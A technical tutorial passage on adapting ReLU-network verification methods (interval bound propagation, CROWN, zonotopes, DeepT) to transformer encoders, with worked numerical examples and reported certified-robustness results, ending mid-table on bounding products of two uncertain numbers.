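# Applying ReLU-network verification methods to transformers

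## What a verifier proves, how it handles ReLU, and what a transformer adds

Neural-network verification is a branch of formal methods, the field that proves properties of programs mathematically. A verifier takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a property of the output, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region, whereas ordinary testing checks one input at a time. For most tasks, nobody can write down a full mathematical definition of correct behaviour. Albarghouthi gives the example of recognising a cat in an image in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). Verification therefore focuses on narrower properties, mainly robustness, which requires that small changes to an input leave the predicted class unchanged. A proof of such a property for a stated region is called a certificate.

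Even extensive testing can miss failures. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, attacked a small image classifier with projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient towards a harmful perturbation. After 200 steps and ten random restarts, the classifier still recognised a handwritten eight under the worst perturbation found. Exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same size limit that changed the prediction to a two.

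Researchers developed the most mature verifiers for feed-forward networks with ReLU activations. These networks alternate between an affine map, which multiplies numbers by fixed weights and adds constants, and the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which acts on each number separately. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain both operations and several others.

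### The lowest margin in a ball

Let x₀ be an input that the network classifies correctly, and let the margin m(x) be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The verification problem is to find the lowest margin over a ball of radius ε around x₀:

M(ε) = min { m(x) : ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε }

The choice of p determines the shape of the ball. With p = 2 it is round. With p = ∞ it is a box, in which each coordinate can change independently by up to ε. With p = 1 the absolute changes to the coordinates can sum to at most ε. If M(ε) is positive, no input in the ball changes the prediction.

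Computing M(ε) exactly is hard, and the ReLUs are the reason. Each unit is either active, passing a positive number through unchanged, or inactive, returning zero. Fix the state of every unit and the network becomes linear, so that a linear program settles the question. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved the problem NP-complete, which puts it among a large family of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. (Strictly, the search for a counterexample is NP-complete, and the proof that none exists belongs to the mirror-image class, coNP.)

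*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a construction that shows exact verification is at least as hard as MaxCut, a classic NP-hard problem. Each vertex i of an arbitrary graph gets an input xᵢ between 0 and 1. Each edge between i and j gets two units, ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) and ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ), which sum to |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The network's output is the total over all edges. With the other inputs fixed, the output is convex in each input and so reaches its maximum when that input is 0 or 1. The maximum over the whole box therefore occurs at a corner. A corner divides the vertices into a group at 0 and a group at 1, and the output there is the number of edges between the groups. Deciding whether the output stays at or below k on the whole box therefore also decides whether the graph has a cut of more than k edges.

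Verification remains hard in the worst case even for small networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) established this for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) for networks four units wide with a single input between 0 and 1. The latter also shows that approximation is hard, since even distinguishing a lowest output of zero from one well above zero is NP-hard. Soltanalian shows that hardness survives small random noise on every coefficient, so it does not depend on finely balanced weights. These results do not imply that a typical trained network is hard to verify, but they do mean that no exact method has a useful guarantee on its running time.

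Transformers are no easier to verify, since an encoder layer usually contains a ReLU network. Attention also uses an exponential, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the exact complexity class for smooth functions of this kind as an open research question. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows that if the input length is not fixed, whether some input makes an encoder accept is undecidable in general. Verifying robustness around a given sentence avoids that problem because the sentence fixes the length.

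A proven lower bound L on M(ε) is enough for a certificate, as long as L is positive. A verifier that computes such a bound is sound, meaning it never certifies a false property. It need not be complete, meaning able to settle every case given enough time. When L is negative, the network may have a real counterexample or the bound may be loose, so the verifier should report "unknown". Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, call the second case a false alarm, and most work on transformer verification aims to reduce false alarms.

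Giving up completeness makes the verifier much faster. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) report in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that the exact solver Reluplex takes several hours for one example on a network of 300 neurons. Their method, CROWN, bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Each run gives a yes-or-no certificate for one ε, so they use binary search to find the largest ε that passes, called the certified radius. This radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified input, so a small one can mean either that the network is fragile or that the verifier's bounds are loose.

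### Intervals, the triangle and backward substitution

The crudest way to obtain L is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network, layer by layer. For an affine map y = Wx + b, write each input interval as a centre μ and a half-width r. The output intervals then have centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. For ReLU, or any other increasing function, applying the function to the two ends of the input interval gives the ends of the output interval. Gowal and colleagues say IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

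IBP is sound, but it does not track how numbers vary together. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example without any ReLU. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Then y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. IBP bounds y₁ and y₂ each between −2 and 2, treats them as independent, and so bounds their sum between −4 and 4. These errors compound with depth. They also depend on the network. Gowal and colleagues found that training against the IBP bound produces networks on which the bound is fairly tight.

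CROWN keeps track of shared inputs by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of constants. Suppose that the number z entering a ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the unit is the identity, and if u ≤ 0 it is zero; both cases are already linear. Otherwise the range straddles the kink, and the linear relaxation is

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the endpoints (l, 0) and (u, u) of the graph. Since ReLU is convex, its graph cannot rise above that line. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope from 0 to 1, because such a line is at or below zero for negative z and at or below z for positive z. The tightest convex region around the graph is the triangle that the upper line forms with the two lower lines y = 0 and y = z.

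Keeping both lower lines would be tighter, but the number of combinations would double with each such unit in a sum. DeepPoly, the system Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) present in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, therefore keeps one, choosing the slope α that leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines. That area is ½u(u − l) when α = 0 and ½(−l)(u − l) when α = 1, so DeepPoly takes α = 1 when u > −l and α = 0 when u < −l. CROWN uses the same rule except when u = −l. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always made the lower line parallel to the upper one. Zhang and colleagues chose the slope separately for each unit and obtained certified radii 19 to 26 per cent larger than Fast-Lin's on large ReLU networks for images of digits and objects.

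The lines then have to travel through the network, and CROWN moves them backwards, from the output to the input. Begin with the margin as a linear function of the last hidden units h:

m = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + d

To find a lower bound, replace each hᵢ by one of its two lines according to the sign of its coefficient. Where cᵢ is positive, use the lower line, because a smaller hᵢ makes the margin smaller. Where cᵢ is negative, use the upper line, because a larger hᵢ makes the margin smaller. The result is linear in the numbers that enter the ReLUs. Those are affine functions of the previous layer, so one can insert them exactly, gather the coefficients, and repeat. At the input there remains a single linear function a·x + b that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. Its minimum has a closed form:

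L = a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

For a box, the last norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. This method improves on intervals because paths cancel while the coefficients are still symbolic, before the minimum is taken.

The procedure needs l and u for every ReLU before it can draw the lines. CROWN computes these intermediate bounds by treating each hidden number in turn as the output and substituting back from there. For a network of k layers with n units each, the total computation grows as k²n³, which is polynomial but far more than IBP requires.

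### A two-neuron network in numbers

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the difference. Let x₀ = 0 and ε = 1, so that x runs from −1 to 1, and let

z₁ = 4x + 3, z₂ = 2x, h₁ = ReLU(z₁), h₂ = ReLU(z₂), m = h₁ − h₂ + 1.5.

The true lowest margin is 1.5, which occurs for x at or below −0.75, where both units are inactive. Everywhere else, h₁ exceeds h₂.

IBP computes that z₁ lies between −1 and 7 and z₂ between −2 and 2. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies between 0 and 7 and h₂ between 0 and 2. The lowest margin consistent with those intervals is 0 − 2 + 1.5 = −0.5, so the proof fails. But no input gives both h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2, because the first requires x near −1 and the second requires x = 1.

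CROWN starts from the coefficients of the margin:

- The coefficient of h₁ is +1, so h₁ needs its lower line. For this unit l = −1 and u = 7, and the two candidate areas are 28 for α = 0 and 4 for α = 1. The area rule picks α = 1, giving h₁ ≥ z₁ = 4x + 3.
- The coefficient of h₂ is −1, so h₂ needs its upper line. With l = −2 and u = 2 this is h₂ ≤ ½(z₂ + 2) = x + 1.

Together they give m ≥ (4x + 3) − (x + 1) + 1.5 = 3x + 3.5. On the ball, this bound is lowest at x = −1, where it equals 0.5. The bound is therefore positive for every x between −1 and 1, which certifies the prediction there.

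The choice of slope affects the bound as much as the choice of method. With α = 0 for the first unit, the same calculation gives −0.5, no better than IBP. With α = ¼, the two terms in x cancel and the bound rises to 1.25, close to the true value of 1.5. Alpha-CROWN searches for such slopes by gradient descent. The certified radius also depends on the slope and method. On this network, IBP certifies every radius below 0.75 and CROWN with the area rule certifies every radius below 1.125, even though no perturbation of any size changes the prediction.

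In the larger worked example of Singh and colleagues, the analysis bounds one output score between 1 and 5.5 and the other between 0 and 2. Subtracting these ranges gives a lower bound of −1 on the difference, which is too loose to prove that the first score is always higher. Substituting the difference back to the input raises the lower bound to 1, which does prove it. A verifier should therefore bound the margin directly rather than computing it from separate bounds on the scores.

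### One encoder layer, step by step

Most work on transformer verification concerns encoders, the type of transformer that models such as BERT use to classify text. The input is a matrix X in which each row is an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents one word. Liu and colleagues describe the encoder layer in the following order.

1. **Projections.** Three trained weight matrices turn each row of X into a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ.
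2. **Scores.** For every pair of positions the layer computes the attention score sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors.
3. **Softmax.** The scores in each row become positive weights that sum to one: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ)/Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).
4. **Weighted sum.** The output at position i is Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, a mixture of the value vectors of all positions.
5. **Residual addition.** The layer adds its own input X to the result.
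6. **Normalisation.** In the standard version, each row has its mean subtracted, is divided by its standard deviation, and passes through a trained rescaling.
7. **Feed-forward part.** Each row goes through an affine map, a ReLU and a second affine map.
8. **Second addition and normalisation.** Steps 5 and 6 repeat around the feed-forward part.

Several attention heads usually run steps 1 to 4 in parallel with different weights, and the layer joins their outputs. After the last layer, a pooling step reduces the matrix to class scores. Many models replace the ReLU in step 7 with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape.

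### Which operations are new

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first verification method for transformers. It divides the architecture into linear transformations, nonlinear functions of one variable, and the operations of self-attention. The steps above can be sorted into slightly finer categories, as follows.

| Operation | Where it occurs | What a ReLU verifier needs |
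|---|---|---|
| Affine map | Projections, feed-forward part, subtraction of the mean | Nothing new: exact substitution |
| Residual addition | After attention and after the feed-forward part | Nothing new: exact substitution |
| ReLU | Feed-forward part | Nothing new: the triangle |
| GELU | Feed-forward part of many models | New lines, chosen by cases |
| Exponential | Softmax | New lines: chord above, tangent below |
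| Reciprocal of a positive number | Softmax, normalisation | New lines: chord above, tangent below |
| Square root | Normalisation | New lines: tangent above, chord below |
| Product of two uncertain numbers | Query times key, attention weight times value, normalisation | No counterpart in a ReLU network |
| Quotient of two uncertain numbers | Softmax, normalisation | No counterpart; a reciprocal followed by a product |

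The single-variable functions in the middle of the table can also be bounded by two lines, though choosing the lines takes some care. A convex function such as the exponential lies below the chord through its endpoints and above each of its tangents, so a chord and a tangent supply the two lines. The square root is concave, so its chord lies below it and its tangents above. GELU is convex in some places and concave in others, so it needs a case distinction like the one Zhang and colleagues had already made for the S-shaped functions tanh and sigmoid. The sign rule then handles the lines exactly as it handles the triangle. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, such activations added only about 20 per cent to the running time.

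A ReLU network multiplies uncertain numbers only by fixed weights, which gives a linear result, but a transformer also multiplies uncertain numbers by each other. The query and key in an attention score both depend on the perturbed input, as do the attention weight and value in the weighted sum. Shi and colleagues call this cross-nonlinearity. A line in one variable cannot bound such a product, whose graph is a saddle-shaped surface that needs bounding planes above and below. Softmax adds quotients in which the numerator and denominator both depend on the perturbed input. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, classes softmax as a global activation, as opposed to local ones like ReLU, because each output depends on all the inputs.

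Attention also involves many of these products. With 32 words and query vectors of length 64, computing one head's scores takes 32 × 32 × 64 = 65,536 multiplications, and the weighted sum takes as many again if the value vectors have the same length. If only one word is perturbed, most factors in the first layer are still fixed numbers. But attention mixes the perturbation into every position, so from the second layer on, practically every factor is uncertain.

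### The regions used in tests

For language models, the usual region is a ball around the embedding of one word. Shi and colleagues let the embedding at one position move by up to ε in the 1-, 2- or ∞-norm and keep the other words fixed. They run the verifier for each position in the sentence and report the smallest and average certified radius. A variant perturbs two positions together. Hardly any point in such a ball is the embedding of an actual word, so the certificate's meaning for language is a separate question.

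Plain intervals do badly on attention in their tests on small sentiment classifiers. The table gives average radii in the 2-norm for ten correctly classified Yelp reviews. The last column gives the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that flips the prediction, which no valid certified radius can exceed.

| Encoder layers | IBP | Linear bounds | Nearest word that flips the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
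| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Adding a second layer divides the IBP radius by about 1,400, and adding a third divides it by another 300. The linear bounds shrink by factors of only about three and two, but they still fall from roughly half of the distance to the nearest word that flips the prediction (last column) to about 7 per cent of it. That distance barely changes with depth. Some of the gap may be real fragility between words, since a point closer than any flipping word could also flip the prediction. But the gap grows with depth, as expected if relaxation errors accumulate layer by layer.

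For images, the region is a box in which each pixel may rise or fall by up to ε, independently of the others. Checking every image in the box is infeasible, as Singh and colleagues note, because a 784-pixel handwritten digit with only two permitted values per pixel already yields 2⁷⁸⁴ images. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) applies the image version to small attention classifiers that treat a picture as a sequence of patches, with ε = 0.02 among the sizes it tests. All positions are perturbed from the start, so even the first attention layer must multiply uncertain numbers throughout.

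## Carrying bounds through a transformer: backward, forward and zonotope methods

Once a verifier has lines or planes for every operation, it has to choose which direction to carry them through the network. CROWN works backwards from the output, but a verifier can also work forwards from the input. For a transformer, this choice greatly affects how long verification takes, because attention connects every position in the sentence to every other.

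### Forward and backward passes

In a forward pass, the verifier stores two linear functions of the input for every value the network computes, one as a lower bound and one as an upper bound. It builds each new pair from the pairs stored for the values that feed into that computation. One pass therefore produces all the bounds, including the intermediate ones. A backward method like CROWN has to start a new pass for each value that needs bounds.

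Both passes bound the output with linear functions of the input, but the backward pass usually gives tighter bounds. For example, let x lie between −1 and 1, let h = ReLU(x), and let a later affine map compute a = h + 1 and b = h. The difference a − b is always 1. Suppose the verifier relaxes the ReLU as 0 ≤ h ≤ (x + 1)/2.

- The forward pass stores a ≥ 1 and b ≤ (x + 1)/2. From these it can prove only that a − b ≥ (1 − x)/2, which falls to 0 at x = 1.
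- The backward pass starts with coefficient +1 on a and −1 on b. Rewriting both in terms of h gives h a coefficient of 1 − 1 = 0, so the pass finds the exact answer, 1, and the error in the relaxation of h never enters.

Shi and colleagues make this argument for feed-forward networks in general by tracking the gap between the slopes of the upper and lower functions. In a forward pass, each affine layer multiplies that gap by |W|, the absolute values of its weights, so errors can only add up. In a backward pass, the layer multiplies the gap by W itself, so positive and negative entries can cancel.

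### Cross-position dependency

In the feed-forward part of an encoder layer, a number at position i depends only on position i of the previous step, whereas an attention output at position i depends on all positions. Shi and colleagues call this cross-position dependency, and it makes a fully backward pass require a lot of computation.

They divide the network into m sub-layers, roughly one per operation (m here counts sub-layers, not the margin). To bound sub-layer l, a fully backward pass needs coefficients on each earlier sub-layer l′. Once the pass crosses an attention layer, it needs a separate coefficient matrix for every pair of positions, one in l and one in l′. There are O(m²) pairs of sub-layers and n² pairs of positions in a sentence of n words, so the pass needs O(m²n²) matrices. With 20 sub-layers and 32 words, m²n² is 409,600. If positions stayed separate, the figure would be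 m²n, or 12,800.

### Forward inside attention, backward elsewhere

Shi and colleagues' method avoids most of these matrices by changing direction at each attention layer. It handles the first attention layer as follows.

1. **Queries, keys and values.** The verifier substitutes each of these back to the input and stores a lower and an upper linear function for it. These are functions of the perturbed embeddings only. The other words are constants, and their contribution goes into the constant term.
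2. **Scores.** Each product of a query entry q and a key entry k lies between two planes of the form αq + βk + γ. The verifier replaces q and k by their stored functions, choosing the lower or the upper one by CROWN's sign rule. Adding the results over all entries gives two linear functions of the perturbed embeddings for each score.
3. **Softmax.** The same sign rule carries the functions through the exponential, the sum over positions, the reciprocal of that sum and the final product.
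4. **Weighted sum.** Attention weights and values now play the part that queries and keys played in step 2. Every attention output ends up with two linear functions of the perturbed embeddings.
5. **Later sub-layers.** To bound a number after the attention layer, the verifier substitutes backwards, but only as far as the attention outputs. There it inserts the stored functions and arrives at the input in one step.

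At the second attention layer the procedure repeats, and later backward passes stop there instead of at the first.

The forward part stores one matrix for each sub-layer and position, or O(mn) matrices. The backward part crosses only operations that keep positions separate, so it needs coefficients only from each position to itself, which takes O(m²n) matrices. The whole method therefore also needs O(m²n) matrices, a factor of n fewer than before.

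The count assumes that few words are perturbed. A forward matrix has one column for each coordinate of each perturbed embedding, so it is n times as wide when all n words are perturbed as when one is. The forward part then takes as much space as O(mn²) matrices of the one-word width. This is still less than m²n² when the network has many sub-layers, but the saving is smaller.

The method also loses some tightness. Two attention outputs may share a relaxation error from an earlier layer, just as a and b share the error of h above. Once each output has its own stored functions, that shared error can no longer cancel. Shi and colleagues measured the loss by running all three schemes on small sentiment classifiers, perturbing one word at a time. They cut the hidden sizes by 75 per cent so that the fully backward scheme could finish. The table gives average certified radii in the 2-norm and computation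 times on one graphics card, for Yelp reviews and for SST, a set of sentences from film reviews.

| Scheme | Yelp radius | Yelp time | SST radius | SST time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully forward | 0.599 | 12.4 s | 0.366 | 12.6 s |
| Fully backward | 0.947 | 140.4 s | 0.439 | 178.8 s |
| Mixed | 0.946 | 26.0 s | 0.439 | 24.3 s |

The mixed scheme produces almost the same radii as the backward scheme, in about a fifth of the time on Yelp and a seventh on SST. The forward scheme is twice as fast as the mixed scheme, but its radii are smaller than the backward ones, by 37 per cent on Yelp and 17 per cent on SST. The schemes rank the same way under the other norms, and the largest gap between forward and backward radii is 42 per cent, for the 1-norm on Yelp.

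This is good evidence for shallow models but weak evidence for deep ones, because Shi and colleagues do not give the number of layers in this comparison and their main experiments stop at three. Shared errors stop cancelling at each additional attention layer, so the gap between the mixed and backward schemes could widen with depth.

### Backward substitution on any computation graph

Shi and colleagues derived their scheme by hand for one architecture, as other groups had done for residual, recurrent and graph networks. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) compares this to the time before automatic differentiation, when researchers had to program the gradients of every new network themselves. The paper's library, auto_LiRPA, computes linear bounds for an ordinary PyTorch model without requiring the user to derive anything.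 Current verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use it to compute their bounds, so they can take a transformer as input.

The library represents the network as a computation graph, with a node for each operation and an arrow from each node to the nodes that use its result. Each type of operation needs one local rule, which takes the coefficients on a node's output and returns coefficients on the node's inputs, plus a constant, such that the bound stays valid. For affine maps and ReLUs, the rules are CROWN's.

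1. Give the output node the coefficient 1 and every other node 0.
2. Take a node whose successors are all finished and apply its rule. Add the resulting coefficients to any that its inputs already hold, and set the node's own coefficient to 0.
3. Repeat until only the network's inputs have coefficients.

The condition in step 2 is needed for residual connections, where the input of an attention layer feeds both the attention operations and the addition after them. If the algorithm processed that input as soon as coefficients arrived by one path, it would have to process it again for the other path and would lose any cancellation between the two. Waiting lets the coefficients add up first. Xu and colleagues prove that the weighted sum of node values plus the constant is still a valid bound on the output when the algorithm ends. The same algorithm therefore works for transformers once it has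 rules for their additional operations. Xu and colleagues credit Shi and colleagues with being the first to handle the multiplication of two uncertain matrices.

On general graphs, too, running a separate backward pass for every intermediate bound requires a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues therefore offer two combinations that need less. One obtains all intermediate bounds from a forward pass, the other from IBP, and both use a backward pass only for the final output. Shi and colleagues instead switch direction according to the part of the network.

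Xu and colleagues tested the combinations on a transformer that classifies SST sentences by sentiment. Their region contained the sentences formed by replacing up to δ words, each with a synonym from that word's own list. Linear bounds suit this region because the final bound is a sum with one term per word, so a dynamic program can minimize it. The program goes through the sentence word by word and keeps the lowest total for each number of replacements used so far. The lowest total at the end is the minimum of the linear bound over every allowed sentence.

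The table shows the percentage of test sentences that each method verified on a normally trained transformer, which classified 82.0 per cent correctly without any replacement.

| Words replaced, at most | IBP | Forward | Forward, then backward for the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 60.6 | 65.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 47.1 | 51.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 35.0 | 38.7 |

A single backward pass for the output adds about four percentage points to the forward result. IBP verifies almost nothing, and its result does not change with the number of replacements, probably because separate intervals for each word cannot represent a limit on how many words change together.

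Training made a larger difference than the direction of the pass. When Xu and colleagues trained the transformer against IBP-plus-backward bounds for six replacements, they could verify 77.4 per cent of sentences at six replacements, but ordinary accuracy fell to 78.5 per cent. Training and verifying with IBP alone did nearly as well, at 76.6 per cent. The choice of method therefore matters most when certifying a model that wasn't trained for verification.

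### Zonotopes: a forward pass with shared errors

The forward pass in the first example was loose because it stored separate bounds for a and b and lost the fact that both contain the same error. A zonotope keeps that information. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a sequence of affine forms with common generators. Each number in the network equals a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms, which can take any value between −1 and 1 and are shared by all the numbers.

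An affine map acts exactly on such a set, since it only changes centres and weights. A nonlinear function needs a relaxation, whose error becomes a new noise term. For the ReLU in the example, h lies between the parallel lines x/2 and (x + 1)/2, so the zonotope stores

h = x/2 + 1/4 + e/4, with e between −1 and 1.

Then a = x/2 + 5/4 + e/4 and b = x/2 + 1/4 + e/4. Subtracting b from a cancels x and e and leaves exactly 1. The zonotope method gives the same answer as the backward pass, but in a forward pass.

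Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, brought this approach to attention with a verifier called DeepT. An ordinary zonotope describes a box well but a round ball badly. If a word's embedding has 256 coordinates and moves within a ball in the 2-norm, the smallest box around the ball has corners √256 = 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. DeepT therefore uses a multi-norm zonotope, which has two groups of noise terms:

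x = c + Aφ + Bε, with ‖φ‖ₚ ≤ 1 and each εⱼ between −1 and 1.

The vector φ describes the original perturbation and keeps its ℓp-ball shape, with p = 1 or 2. The vector ε contains the errors that later relaxations add. At the input, A is the radius of the ball times the identity matrix for the perturbed word, and B is empty. The range of coordinate i is cᵢ ± (‖Aᵢ‖_q + ‖Bᵢ‖₁), where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are rows of the matrices and 1/p + 1/q = 1. CROWN also uses the q-norm for a ball at the input.

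### Multiplying noise terms

A dot product multiplies two affine forms. For a single query entry and key entry with ordinary noise terms, write q = c + Σⱼ aⱼεⱼ and k = d + Σⱼ bⱼεⱼ. Then

qk = cd + Σⱼ (c bⱼ + d aⱼ)εⱼ + Σⱼ Σₗ aⱼbₗ εⱼεₗ.

The first two parts already have the form of a zonotope. The last part contains products of noise terms, which a zonotope cannot represent. The verifier computes a range for this part, adds the midpoint of the range to the centre, and covers the rest with a new noise term. For a dot product, the verifier can first sum these parts over all entries of the query and key, so that each attention score needs only one new noise term instead of one per multiplication.

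A careful way to compute the range is to go through every pair of noise terms, using the fact that a square εⱼ² lies between 0 and 1, while a product of two different terms lies between −1 and 1. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of noise terms. A quicker way is to bound the two sums separately and multiply the results. DeepT-Fast, the faster version of the verifier, uses quick bounds of this type.

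If q = 2 + e and k = 2 − e, with e between −1 and 1, their product is 4 − e², which lies between 3 and 4. The careful calculation finds this range and stores the product as 3.5 + 0.5e′, where e′ is a new noise term. The quick calculation bounds −e² only between −1 and 1, so it stores 4 + e′, which ranges from 3 to 5. Interval arithmetic treats q and k as independent numbers between 1 and 3, which gives a range from 1 to 9.

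### Why noise terms accumulate

Every relaxation of an uncertain number adds a noise term. In *Source code for boundlab.zono*, part of an open-source zonotope verifier, the program applies the slopes of a relaxation and then creates a new noise symbol for the approximation error. In attention, one head processing 32 words has 32 × 32 = 1,024 scores, which can each add a term, and the exponentials can add another 1,024. The reciprocals, the final products of softmax and the weighted sum add more, and other heads and layers repeat the process. Every later number in the network may need a coefficient for each of these terms, so memory grows with the number of terms, and the time for a careful dot product grows with the square of that number.

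The verifier limits the number of noise terms by merging the less important ones. It ranks the terms by the total size of their coefficients, keeps a fixed number of the largest, and removes the rest. For each coordinate, it adds up the absolute values of the removed coefficients and uses the sum as the coefficient of one new noise term that affects only that coordinate. The new set contains the old one, so the method remains sound.

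Merging loses some of the shared information that made the zonotope tight. If the verifier merges e in the example above, a and b receive separate noise terms, each with coefficient 1/4. The x terms still cancel but the errors do not, so a − b, which was exactly 1, now ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. Keeping more terms gives tighter bounds but uses more memory. Merging every error term would reduce the error part of the zonotope to plain intervals, although the zonotope would still track the original perturbation φ.

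### How DeepT compares with linear bounds

Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times those of the previous state of the art. Their code release, *DeepT*, includes Shi and colleagues' mixed scheme as a baseline called CROWN-BaF (for "backward and forward"). Its introductory example certifies a six-layer transformer. The experiments that use only DeepT-Fast and CROWN-BaF need a graphics card with at least 11 gigabytes of memory, and the full set needs 24.

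Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that DeepT is notably more efficient than backward propagation but does not outperform it in verification results. They cite Shi and colleagues for backward propagation. If they mean the mixed scheme, their claim contradicts the 28-fold gain. They make this claim in their survey of related work, and their own experiments use the method of Shi and colleagues as the baseline, not DeepT.

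On the earlier Yelp models, no verifier could have improved the average certified radius 28-fold in the 2-norm, because no valid radius can exceed the distance to the nearest word that flips the prediction. That distance was 2.1 times the average certified radius for one layer, 7.4 times for two and 15 times for three. A 28-fold gain needs cases where the mixed scheme's radii fall further below this limit, such as deeper models, the 1-norm or the standard form of normalisation, with which Shi and colleagues obtained far smaller radii.

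Both statements could therefore be correct if Huang and colleagues mean fully backward propagation. Zonotopes and fully backward passes both let shared errors cancel across attention layers, whereas the mixed scheme loses that cancellation at each layer. DeepT would then outperform the mixed scheme on deep models and roughly match a fully backward pass with less computation. DeepT's advantage over the mixed scheme is better supported because it was measured. It is less certain that DeepT is as tight as a fully backward pass, since that claim rests on a remark about related work.

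DeepT also handled a larger set of word substitutions than Xu and colleagues had tested. Bonaert and colleagues used it to certify long sentences in which every word could be replaced at the same time by any of its synonyms. They report a high success rate on sentences for which checking each combination of synonyms would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

### Choosing by depth, length and number of perturbed words

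For a model of one to three layers, the mixed scheme is a sensible default because it nearly matched the fully backward radii with a fraction of the computation. Deeper models give a stronger reason to use a zonotope, or fully backward passes if time allows. But zonotopes can also fail with depth. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), passing a zonotope through the encoder layer by layer collapsed in every multi-layer test on a small synthetic transformer with four layers, four positions and eight numbers per position.

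The alternative used there approximates all layers before the one being analyzed by a single linear map, their Jacobian at the original input. The number of noise terms then does not depend on depth, and the method succeeded in every test where the layer-by-layer version had failed. However, it estimates the linear map's error from 30 sampled points and multiplies it by a safety factor of 1.5. The error could be larger between the samples, so the results are not certificates in the strict sense.

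Fully backward passes scale worst with sentence length because they need matrices for all n² pairs of positions. The mixed scheme reduces the number of matrices by a factor of n. A zonotope avoids the matrices between positions, but the attention scores alone can add up to n² noise terms per head. Doubling the sentence length can therefore quadruple the number of new terms, and a verifier with a fixed memory limit has to merge a larger share of them.

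The forward functions of the mixed scheme and the φ part of a multi-norm zonotope both need a coefficient for every perturbed coordinate, so they take the least computation when one or two words change. A backward pass from the margin has a single row of coefficients, however many inputs are perturbed. For images, where every patch changes, this favours computing intermediate bounds quickly with IBP or a forward pass, then bounding the margin with a backward pass.

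Perturbing more words also reduces the certified radius, whichever method the verifier uses. With two perturbed words, Shi and colleagues obtained average Yelp radii of 0.290, 0.078 and 0.035 for one, two and three layers, which are 49 to 60 per cent of the one-word radii. The comparison is approximate because the two-word tests used sentences of at most 16 words instead of 32. Much of the reduction comes from the final linear bound, which subtracts ε times a norm of the coefficients for each perturbed word, rather than from looser relaxations. If two words have equal influence, adding the second doubles the amount subtracted and halves the largest ε the verifier can certify, even if the linear bound itself stays the same.

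## Bounding a product of two uncertain numbers with planes

Attention multiplies query entries by key entries, and attention weights by value entries. These products are the main operations for which a ReLU verifier has no rule.

The problem slightly predates transformer verification. In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) verified LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time and multiply their stored state by adjustable gates. They called the problem cross-nonlinearity, the term Shi and colleagues later used for attention, and searched for bounding planes by gradient descent. Shi and colleagues considered this too inefficient for attention, which has far more products, and derived a formula for the planes instead.

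Bounds on xy that depend on only one variable are too loose. Let x lie between 0 and 2 and y between −1 and 3. At x = 1, the product can be anything from −1 to 3, so an upper bound that depends only on x must be at least 3 there, even when y = −1 and the product is −1. A plane can also slope in the y direction, so it can give a tighter upper bound at y = −1.

### Four inequalities and four planes

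Suppose the intermediate bounds place x between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Then x − l_x and y − l_y are both at least zero, and so is their product. Multiplying out (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives

xy − l_y x − l_x y + l_x l_y ≥ 0, and therefore xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y.

The right-hand side is a plane that lies below the product everywhere on the rectangle. The distances to the other ends of the intervals give three more planes in the same way.

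| Starting inequality | Resulting bound | Edges where the bound is exact |
|---|---|---|
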